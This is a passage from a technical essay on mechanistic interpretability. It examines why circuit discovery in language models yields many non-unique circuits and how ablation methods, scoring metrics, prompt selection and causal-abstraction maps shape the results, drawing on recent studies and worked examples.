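| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Smallest flipping subset, median across questions (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neurons | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

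The full group was rarely necessary, and for 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two separate parts of it were each enough.

This happened mostly when the model had low confidence, measured by how far the right answer's logit exceeded the intermediate answer's. Separate flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where this gap was less than 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and calls the finding exploratory.

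The same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up, though. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so the group divides into four separate sets that each work. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons. There are 792 sets of seven, but any two of them overlap because there are only 12 neurons. The effects in Yavuz's groups did roughly add up, so whether a group looks unique depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

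The models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz chose the 12 neurons mainly for their individual effects. That choice could miss neurons that matter only in combination, and any alternatives outside the group. A subset that flips an answer is also not a circuit, because it doesn't have to produce the original answer by itself.

Some of the effect came from disruption alone. Values from an unrelated two-step question also cut the lead by 85% to 92%, depending on the model, while values from the matching simpler question cut it by more than 150%. In another experiment, on capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. A group can therefore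 pass the comparison with random neurons without carrying any information about the question.

### Different circuits for one task

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of GPT-2 Small, but a few examples are enough to show that a circuit isn't unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for them deliberately. They learned a mask over the edges, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges that they had already found. Each new search minimised

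fidelity loss + λₛ · sparsity loss + λ_c · completeness loss + λₒ · overlap loss.

The fidelity term rewards a circuit for giving the right answers, the sparsity term for being small, and the overlap term for being new. The completeness term rewards a circuit for containing what the task needs, so that the rest of the model fails at the task without it. The λs weight the terms.

For IOI, two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289, each picked the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, and 11 edges appeared in all of them. Even without the overlap penalty, the circuits from 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points had 20 edges in common.

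Neither circuit can sustain the behaviour when the other is removed from the full model. Removing either one cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. Finding two circuits therefore doesn't show that the model has two separate mechanisms for the task.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many solutions. If the score is roughly a sum of contributions from individual edges, many different subsets will have almost the same sum. Suppose 40 edges each contribute a whole number from 0 to 100. These edges have about 1.1 trillion subsets but at most 4,001 possible totals, so at least one total must come from more than 270 million subsets. A circuit can also pass without matching the model's score exactly, as long as the right name stays ahead. This explains why many circuits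 pass, but the argument relies on the number of subsets and would apply to almost any large sum, so it doesn't show that the model contains many mechanisms.

The smallest circuit found has three edges and picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Its edges run from the prompt to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the value input of attention head 10.7, and from that head to the end of the model. The head's query and key inputs are zero, so its attention can't depend on what the tokens are. The circuit can use little more than which names appear and how often.

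That is probably enough for this task. In the prompt about Mary and John, "John" appears twice and "Mary", the correct answer, appears once. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small found that head 10.7 lowers the scores of names already in the prompt. If it lowers the score of a repeated name more, "Mary" ends up with the higher score. The three edges may therefore pass the test through a shortcut rather than a small version of what the full model does.

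### Backups and corrections

Some of the redundancy arises because language models compensate for damage, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused this behaviour, since it switches off random parts of a network during training and would favour networks with backups. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout. They speculate that training occasionally breaks components, so a network benefits from being able to work without them.

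Backup components increase the number of circuits that pass a faithfulness test. If a circuit leaves out the main component, the test ablates that component, which can activate the backup. A circuit that relies on the backup can then pass, even if the backup does almost nothing in an ordinary run.

Chen and colleagues reject this explanation of their results because they consider their circuits "already present and active during standard model operation". But their main test sets the rest of the model to zero, which might itself cause a backup to take over. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to measure how much each circuit contributes when the model is intact.

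Some of the redundancy is present in ordinary runs, when nothing in the model has been damaged. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language model, layers partly reverse the previous layer's contribution. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. To the extent that a contribution and its correction cancel, a circuit could include both or neither and give a similar output. But GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the circuits that Chen and colleagues found in that model.

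Redundancy also arises because models recall facts through several paths at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yavuz often needed to change only a few, but used two-step questions that the models could only sometimes answer, and patched in values that favoured a specific wrong answer.

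### Do many solutions mean non-identifiability?

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the current standards of mechanistic interpretability do not identify a unique explanation. Their searches were exhaustive, so a better search algorithm wouldn't have changed the result.

The obvious reply is that nothing about these networks is unknown. All 85 circuits in the XOR network compute XOR, so they don't contradict one another, and a request for a circuit that computes XOR has many correct answers. This differs from choosing between a causal chain and a fork, which can't both be true of the same system.

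A faithfulness test shows that a circuit can reproduce the network's behaviour on a task, but people often take the result as showing which circuit the network uses. Méloux and colleagues point out that papers routinely refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. The critics are right to object, because finding one circuit that passes doesn't rule out others. Someone who disables one circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour may find that another part of the network can still produce it.

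Researchers can investigate which circuit a network uses by measuring how much each component adds to the answer's logit in an intact run. This would distinguish a main component from an idle backup. Often, though, many components contribute at once. A complete account then includes all of them, and any smaller circuit is a summary that someone has chosen.

The dispute over interpretations is harder to resolve. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention on the network, a researcher can carry it out and reject at least one of them, as with the gate that might be an OR or a copy. If they predict the same results for every possible intervention, they differ only in how they describe the network. Defenders of the search view can say that no fact is missing in either case. Critics can answer that the description is what matters, because people want an explanation they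 can understand, and they cannot use experiments to choose between equivalent ones. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

I find the search view more convincing for circuits, as long as it drops the claim to have found the only one.

The 85 circuits are all real features of the network, and a list of them leaves nothing out. The critics have a stronger case on interpretations, because no line of code specifies which activations count as "on", and the answer depends on what kinds of reading one allows. They are also right that nobody can list the alternatives in a large model, so a researcher who finds one circuit doesn't know whether it is the only one or one of very many.

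### Why the smallest circuit didn't settle it

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit to break these ties didn't single out one explanation. For example, the 24 interpretations of one circuit all involve the same neurons, so size can't separate them. A mapping that uses one neuron for "at least one input is on" is no smaller than one that uses the other neuron.

When circuits differ in size, the difference may not mean much. Méloux and colleagues question whether one should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. The ranking by size can also depend on whether one counts neurons or edges, since a circuit with fewer neurons may have more edges. The smallest circuit that passes may also be a shortcut, as the three-edge circuit for IOI probably is.

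Chen and colleagues penalised circuit size in their searches and still found very different circuits. A stricter test of behaviour made more difference. When they used Edge Pruning to find IOI circuits that only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined edges. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, that figure rose, but only to 34%.

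## Measurements on language models: how the objective decides the circuit

In their stricter test, Chen and colleagues changed the objective. Each combination of ablation, score, prompts, level of detail and size penalty is a different question about the network, so the circuit found can differ even when the network and the behaviour stay the same.

There is no standard ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods used in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

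### Zeros, averages or values from another prompt

Suppose a component outputs roughly 5 on every prompt in a dataset, and a later component switches on only if it receives at least 3. Replacing the first component's output with zero switches the later component off and breaks the behaviour. Replacing it with its average, or with its value from another prompt, changes almost nothing. A search will therefore keep the first component if it uses zeros and discard it if it uses either of the other values. Both results are correct, because the behaviour depends on the 5 being supplied, but the 5 carries no information about which prompt the network is processing.

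ACDC did badly on the two Tracr programs when it swapped in values from other inputs, because Conmy and colleagues had counted an edge as part of the known circuits if zeroing it would break the program. When Miller and colleagues redefined the known circuits to include only edges that matter under swapping, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the original IOI circuit by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*, replacing component outputs with averages. They considered zero an arbitrary replacement, since later components may rely on a component's usual output as a constant, and found that zeros gave noisy results. They computed the averages from prompts with three different names. One name always appears twice in the IOI prompts, so averages over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated,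 which the model needs for the task.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the ablation method to fit the research question. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

### States the network never reaches by itself

Any of these ablations can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 away. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside the region of natural activations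 unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found such departures in practice with three common types of intervention.

An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call such a state "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. The intervention may then produce the answer a researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. This pathway is the dormant parallel route that Lin and Liu listed among the assumptions behind activation patching.

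Nobody knows which interventions succeed this way in an ordinary model. For *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway has units that switch on only when activity in some direction exceeds its highest value on any of the test prompts. The models answer those prompts exactly as before, but an intervention can trigger a pathway. Repeating the intervention with the pathway disabled shows whether the answer depended on the pathway.

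On a task that involved choosing "he" or "she", the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Treating greater distance as a sign of a false success was therefore worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 across two common distance measures.

Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They repeated each intervention while holding every later neuron within the range it has in natural runs that end in the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. The AUROC was at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when it produced only unusual combinations of normal values.

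In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons operating outside their usual range. The worst cases came from a method that learns which direction to overwrite by maximising its own success rate. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task ran mainly through those pathways. After the researchers blocked the directions that carry the real signal in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the method's successes on a grammar task relied on out-of-range activity.

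This is fairly reassuring about simple patching but less so about circuits, because Liu and Chen changed one layer at one token position, whereas a faithfulness test overwrites nearly everything outside the circuit at once. The worry also qualifies the claim that researchers can carry out any intervention. They can compute the result of any overwrite exactly, but some results describe only how the network behaves when someone interferes with it. Further interventions, such as restricting the later neurons, can expose many of these cases, but not yet all.

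### How to score the output

Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit by how far the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's. This gap averages 3.56 in the full model, and their circuit reproduced 87% of it. A component that raises both names' logits by 5 has no effect on this score, even if it is the reason the model produces a name instead of "the". A score that compares all next-token probabilities would include that component's effect.

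A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

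They also tested the IOI circuit under other reasonable settings. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with values from other prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated components at every token position instead of exempting the positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies edges and positions, had a median score well over 100%.

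The scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

Some of these choices are more meaningful than others. A researcher may have a good reason to prefer averages to zeros, because the two correspond to different questions about the model. The choice to average before or after dividing doesn't seem to correspond to any such question, and a score that depends heavily on a choice like that is a poor measure of the circuit.

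### Which prompts to include

Most methods average each edge's importance over a set of prompts and return one circuit. If the model handles some of those prompts differently from others, the circuit will combine the mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, and the other was recalling which object a prompt had placed in which box. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits that kept 5% of the edges:

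| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the edges in the circuit from the mixed prompts, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit, and 28% with both. Yet this circuit looks at least as good as either of the others, so high faithfulness on a set of prompts doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism for all of them.

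The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences, and compared 136 pairs of circuits. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant's prompts as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for them, then searching for a circuit for each group.

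Failure to transfer is much better evidence of separate mechanisms than a difference in edges. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, after which the model had to predict the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. For each model, they ran ACDC on three samples from each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, which gave 75 circuits in total.

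In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined edges. Circuits from different samples of the same band shared 39%, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the circuits were specialised. Adding the edges unique to one condition to the edges common to all five improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that condition. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

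Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". When edges can substitute for one another, small differences in the prompts can change which ones ACDC keeps. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, so even the shared core depends on allowing for some substitution.

Transfer wasn't always complete. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained many of the edges in the circuits for common words.

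The procedure would also have found broad transfer if it could not detect separate mechanisms. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table relied on MLPs. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a clean division between mechanisms, but it might still miss subtler divisions in an ordinary language model.

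### Whole components or single edges

ACDC returns a list of edges, but researchers often test a circuit by keeping every output of its components, including along edges that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% with these edges alone and about 97% with every output of the components they start from. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 percentage points. A high score on the looser test shows that the circuit includes useful components, but not that the listed edges are enough to connect them.

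But keeping whole components doesn't always raise the score. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they kept only the listed edges. The additional connections can hurt as well as help, and some heads in GPT-2 Small lower the correct name's score. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is specified, so a circuit made of edges should be tested by keeping only those edges.

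### How much to leave out

Faithfulness alone is a poor guide to what a circuit should contain. Wang and colleagues' full IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, and its average logit difference is 0.46 below the model's. A simpler version that leaves out both the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score comes within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference.

They therefore used two more criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside circuit C is ablated, M the full model, and K a set of components to remove from C.

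- **Completeness:** for every K, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there should be some K that makes |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| large. Removing v should matter at least once certain other components are gone.

The second criterion allows for backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

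Checking completeness exactly would mean testing about 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tested a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model caused little disagreement between the two. But a greedy search found subsets that raised the disagreement to as much as 3.09, most of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

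Niels and Iván, in a project for the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, constructed counterexamples to these definitions. In one, component A performs the task by itself, while two other components always output +1 and −1, like the cancelling pair that makes greedy deletion fail. All three together count as faithful, complete and minimal, but so does A alone. A and the +1 component together count as incomplete, and removing the +1 component makes the circuit complete, although completeness is meant to test whether anything is missing. If a researcher treats the two constant components as one, the full circuit is no longer minimal, even though the network is the same.

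In another of their examples, a task needs component A and either B₁ or its backup, B₂. A and B₁ together are faithful and minimal, but the circuit is complete only if it also includes B₂. Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against requiring completeness. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to include the backup, but it isn't needed to describe what the model normally uses.

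Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on roughly half of the prompts. For independence, the scores of what remains after removing the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's. For minimality, removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a path added at random. They tested six circuits:

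| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit scoring 1% below the model on every prompt would lose every comparison and fail. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. A pass means only that the data didn't rule the property out, and for equivalence and independence the researchers didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are still far from arbitrary, since both were significantly more faithful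 than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

One of their results again depended on the kind of ablation. On IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model with values from another prompt did less damage than ablating only the circuit. Ablating the entire model this way reproduces its output on the other prompt, whereas ablating only the circuit mixes values from the two prompts. The pattern disappeared when they ablated with zeros instead.

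No experiment can establish how much accuracy an edge is worth, so researchers have to set the size penalty themselves. Makou and colleagues found that moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed the size of their circuits two- or threefold, but changed how well the condition-specific edges transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points. A conclusion about transfer can therefore hold across thresholds even when the list of edges changes.

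### Sampling from a deterministic network

Once a researcher has fixed the whole objective, a circuit gets the same score every time on the same prompts, because the network adds no randomness. But a claim about how a model performs a task usually covers prompts that nobody has run. An edge can matter more on some prompts than on others, so the choice of prompts adds randomness to the score.

In their study of circuit discovery as statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues measured this variation by computing the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

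Variation of this size can easily change a circuit. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05, and each effect varies independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, a researcher would rank the edges in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and a circuit with room for only one of them would then include the wrong one. With 10,000 prompts, this mistake would be extremely unlikely.

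To see how much this affects real circuits, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset. Averaged over three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. The overlap was 79% with newly generated datasets and 80% with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap under resampling exceeds 80%.

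Changing the method could have a larger effect on the circuit than changing the data. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they ablated edges and combined scores across prompts returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared only about three edges, yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively. More data wouldn't necessarily make the two versions return the same circuit, because their objectives differed.

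Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, whereas some of the instability they measured might come from small samples or approximation errors.

Sampling therefore doesn't bring back the classical problem of identification, but search isn't the only difficulty left, because researchers also need enough prompts to estimate average effects well. This is mostly a matter of computation when a template can generate every prompt, as in the Greater-Than task. It is harder for a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, because nobody can list all the ways to phrase such a request. A larger sample would then make the estimate more precise for the kinds of prompts that researchers had thought to include, but it might not represent the others.

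## Formal results on high-level variables: does identification return?

Collecting more prompts won't show whether a model refuses a request because it judges the request to be harmful. The code specifies the model's attention heads, neurons and the connections between them, but not which activations represent that judgement. Someone has to propose which ones do before an experiment can change them.

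Researchers may know everything about a network's components and still face an identification problem when they explain the network in terms of concepts. This is the most serious objection to the view that only a search remains.

### One network, several graphs

Even before we consider concepts, the code does not determine which nodes to draw. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the output is a + b. In a graph with one node per neuron, both nodes belong to the circuit. But the same two numbers can also be described by their sum, s = a + b, and their difference, d = a − b. A graph with s and d as its nodes gives the right output on every run and correctly predicts the effect of overwriting either neuron. Its circuit is s alone, because d never affects the output. The smallest circuit for the same network therefore has two nodes in one graph and one in the other.

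Mueller and colleagues point out that studies often discuss mechanisms without defining the basic causal units involved. Joshi and colleagues count four common uses of the word "feature" alone: a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit.

Sparse autoencoders don't provide a neutral choice either. Lin and Liu cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. Changing the autoencoder's size therefore changes the nodes, and so the graph to search.

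### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler description of a network is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version. Roughly, a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network if changing something in the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the change first and making it in the algorithm.

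The standard test is the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three digits, X, Y and Z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes X + Y and then adds Z. Take 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 5, 4, 8 as the source input. In the algorithm, replacing the base's running total with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold the running total from the source run into the base run. The network's output depends on what those activations really hold:

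| Content of the copied activations | Output after copying |
|---|---|
| X + Y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| X alone | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| Y + Z | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

One pair of inputs isn't enough. If the source were 5, 4, 7, then swapping in either X + Y or Y + Z from the source would give an output of 12. Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

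The running total may be spread over many neurons that also hold other things. Researchers handle this with an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these to each variable in the algorithm. They convert the activations from both runs, swap the coordinates assigned to the running total, convert back, and let the network continue. A method called distributed alignment search learns the map by gradient descent, adjusting it to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The map is usually linear, meaning each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old activations.

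Even if only linear maps are allowed, several algorithms can fit the same network. Suppose a layer stores the three digits in three neurons, and the next layer adds them in one step. Let the new coordinates be the sum of the first two neurons, their difference, and the third neuron. For the inputs above, swapping in the source's sum of 9 while keeping the base's difference of −1 sets the first two neurons to 4 and 5, so the network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The swap gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis that the network adds X and Y first scores 100%. The hypotheses that it starts with Y and Z or with X and Z also score 100%, even though the network doesn't add any pair first. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues counted in one XOR network were ambiguities of this general kind.

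### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that some map will then perfectly match any algorithm to any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
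- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so it already agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The match covers interchange interventions, in which every new value comes from a run on another input. Sutter and colleagues think real language models come close to meeting the conditions, though they note that the second and third can fail.

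The digit example shows roughly why the theorem holds. There are only 1,000 possible inputs, and each produces different activations. An unlimited map can therefore identify the input from the activations, calculate the running total, and store it in a coordinate. When someone swaps the total, the reverse map has to turn the altered coordinates back into activations. It can return any activations that make the network output 12, and the third condition guarantees that some exist. The map does the addition, so the network might never have computed a running total.

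Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In their first task, a small network learned to decide whether the first two of four items are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two comparisons have the same answer. Linear maps matched an algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately, but much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Nonlinear maps were close to perfectly accurate in every layer, so the evidence that the comparisons are no longer stored separately by the third layer depends on using linear maps. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

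One algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, had an accuracy of around 50% on this yes-or-no task with every map tested. The researchers suspect that the maps weren't powerful enough, since the layers did seem to contain the item. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it.

One experiment on the IOI task tested an algorithm with a single internal variable, which records whether the giver in the second part of the sentence is the first or second person named. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, none of which could do the task. The largest of these models learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps did well only towards the end of training, and their scores roughly tracked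 the model's own performance.

The map's accuracy fell from perfect to low when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the variable. A test on new names would have exposed many of these false matches, although the theorem does not require a map to work on new names.

### Right on the inputs tested

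A simple map can also attribute an output to the wrong cause. The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs, only one of which affects the output. The two inputs are equal in every case considered. The post constructs an abstraction that attributes the output to the input that has no effect, and shows that this abstraction passes a formal test of causal abstraction. The abstraction makes a wrong prediction when the inputs differ.

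A commenter replied that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, in this case that the inputs are equal. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but said the explanation would still not be a good one because the abstraction misdescribes how the model works even on those inputs.

The author is right about that, but the puzzle doesn't show that anything about the model is impossible to discover. A single run that changes only the idle input shows that this input does nothing. The test passed a bad explanation because it didn't include such a run. Researchers make the same omission when they test a language model on prompts in which two properties always occur together. They can fix it by writing prompts that separate the two properties or by overwriting one set of activations at a time.

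### Stating the question

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to prevent such mistakes by specifying the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the intervention class (the changes to the model that the claim is about), and the equivalence class of hypotheses that the evidence leaves open.

A researcher might claim to have found a running total in the network that stores three digits and adds them in one step. The intervention class could be swaps of one linear coordinate between pairs of inputs, and the estimand could be the share of swaps that produce the algorithm's output. The equivalence class would then include all three orders of addition. A score of 100% would support the claim that one can control the output by changing the sum of X and Y, but not the claim that the network adds X and Y first.

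Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method justified. A typical example is a reference to "the circuit" based on patching some activations. A language model did the initial classification, with human oversight. The result also depends on how literally one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may just be a habit of the field. The researchers blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

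Lin and Liu object that papers leave their assumptions unstated, and they list two for causal abstraction. The first is that the match between the network and the algorithm holds under interventions. The second is that the search for a map finds a real match rather than an artefact of the optimisation. Sutter and colleagues' results on untrained models show that the second assumption can fail badly, so an easy check is to run the same search on a network with random weights.

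Lin and Liu judged 30 papers from their abstracts. They found that between 19 and 26 treated a good score as causal support without separating the two, depending on how strictly they resolved disagreements between coders. Under the strict rule, this was true of all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of seven on activation patching. They think patching did better because researchers had already published a lot about how it goes wrong. They propose that researchers number their assumptions in each paper, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

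None of this requires a hidden fact about the network, because an artefact of optimisation is a failure of the search and an unstated class of interventions is a gap in the objective. It is reasonable to demand disclosure on either view, since readers can't interpret a score without knowing what it measures.

### Counterfactuals that anyone can run

Joshi and colleagues claim that counterfactuals about a model are largely unverifiable, which conflicts more directly with the search view. They give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if the activations at layer 5 had been those from "The Colosseum is in". Following Judea Pearl, they divide the answer into three steps. One first infers the background factors that made this run turn out as it did, then changes layer 5, then works out the consequences with those factors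 held fixed. They say ordinary activation patching carries out the second step but lacks the structural model that the other two require.

For a patient, the first step, inferring the background factors, is a serious obstacle because nobody can observe everything that affected the outcome. For a network with fixed weights, the background factors are the prompt and, if the model samples its words at random, the random numbers used. A researcher can record both, so there is nothing to infer. The third step is to run the remaining layers. Patching layer 5 and letting the model continue therefore computes the counterfactual exactly.

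The question must specify which positions to overwrite, since the two prompts may contain different numbers of tokens. If the prompts were the same length and the researcher replaced the whole layer at every position, the later layers would receive exactly what they receive from the Colosseum prompt, so the experiment would be pointless. The result of patching only some positions or components can't be predicted without running the experiment.

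An exact answer to a counterfactual also does not establish what caused the output. In Mueller's cases of overdetermination, removing either of two sufficient causes changes nothing, so a researcher can verify both counterfactuals and still wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, raise a related worry about interaction effects hidden in patching results. When components interact, the measured effect of one partly reflects what the others were doing at the time.

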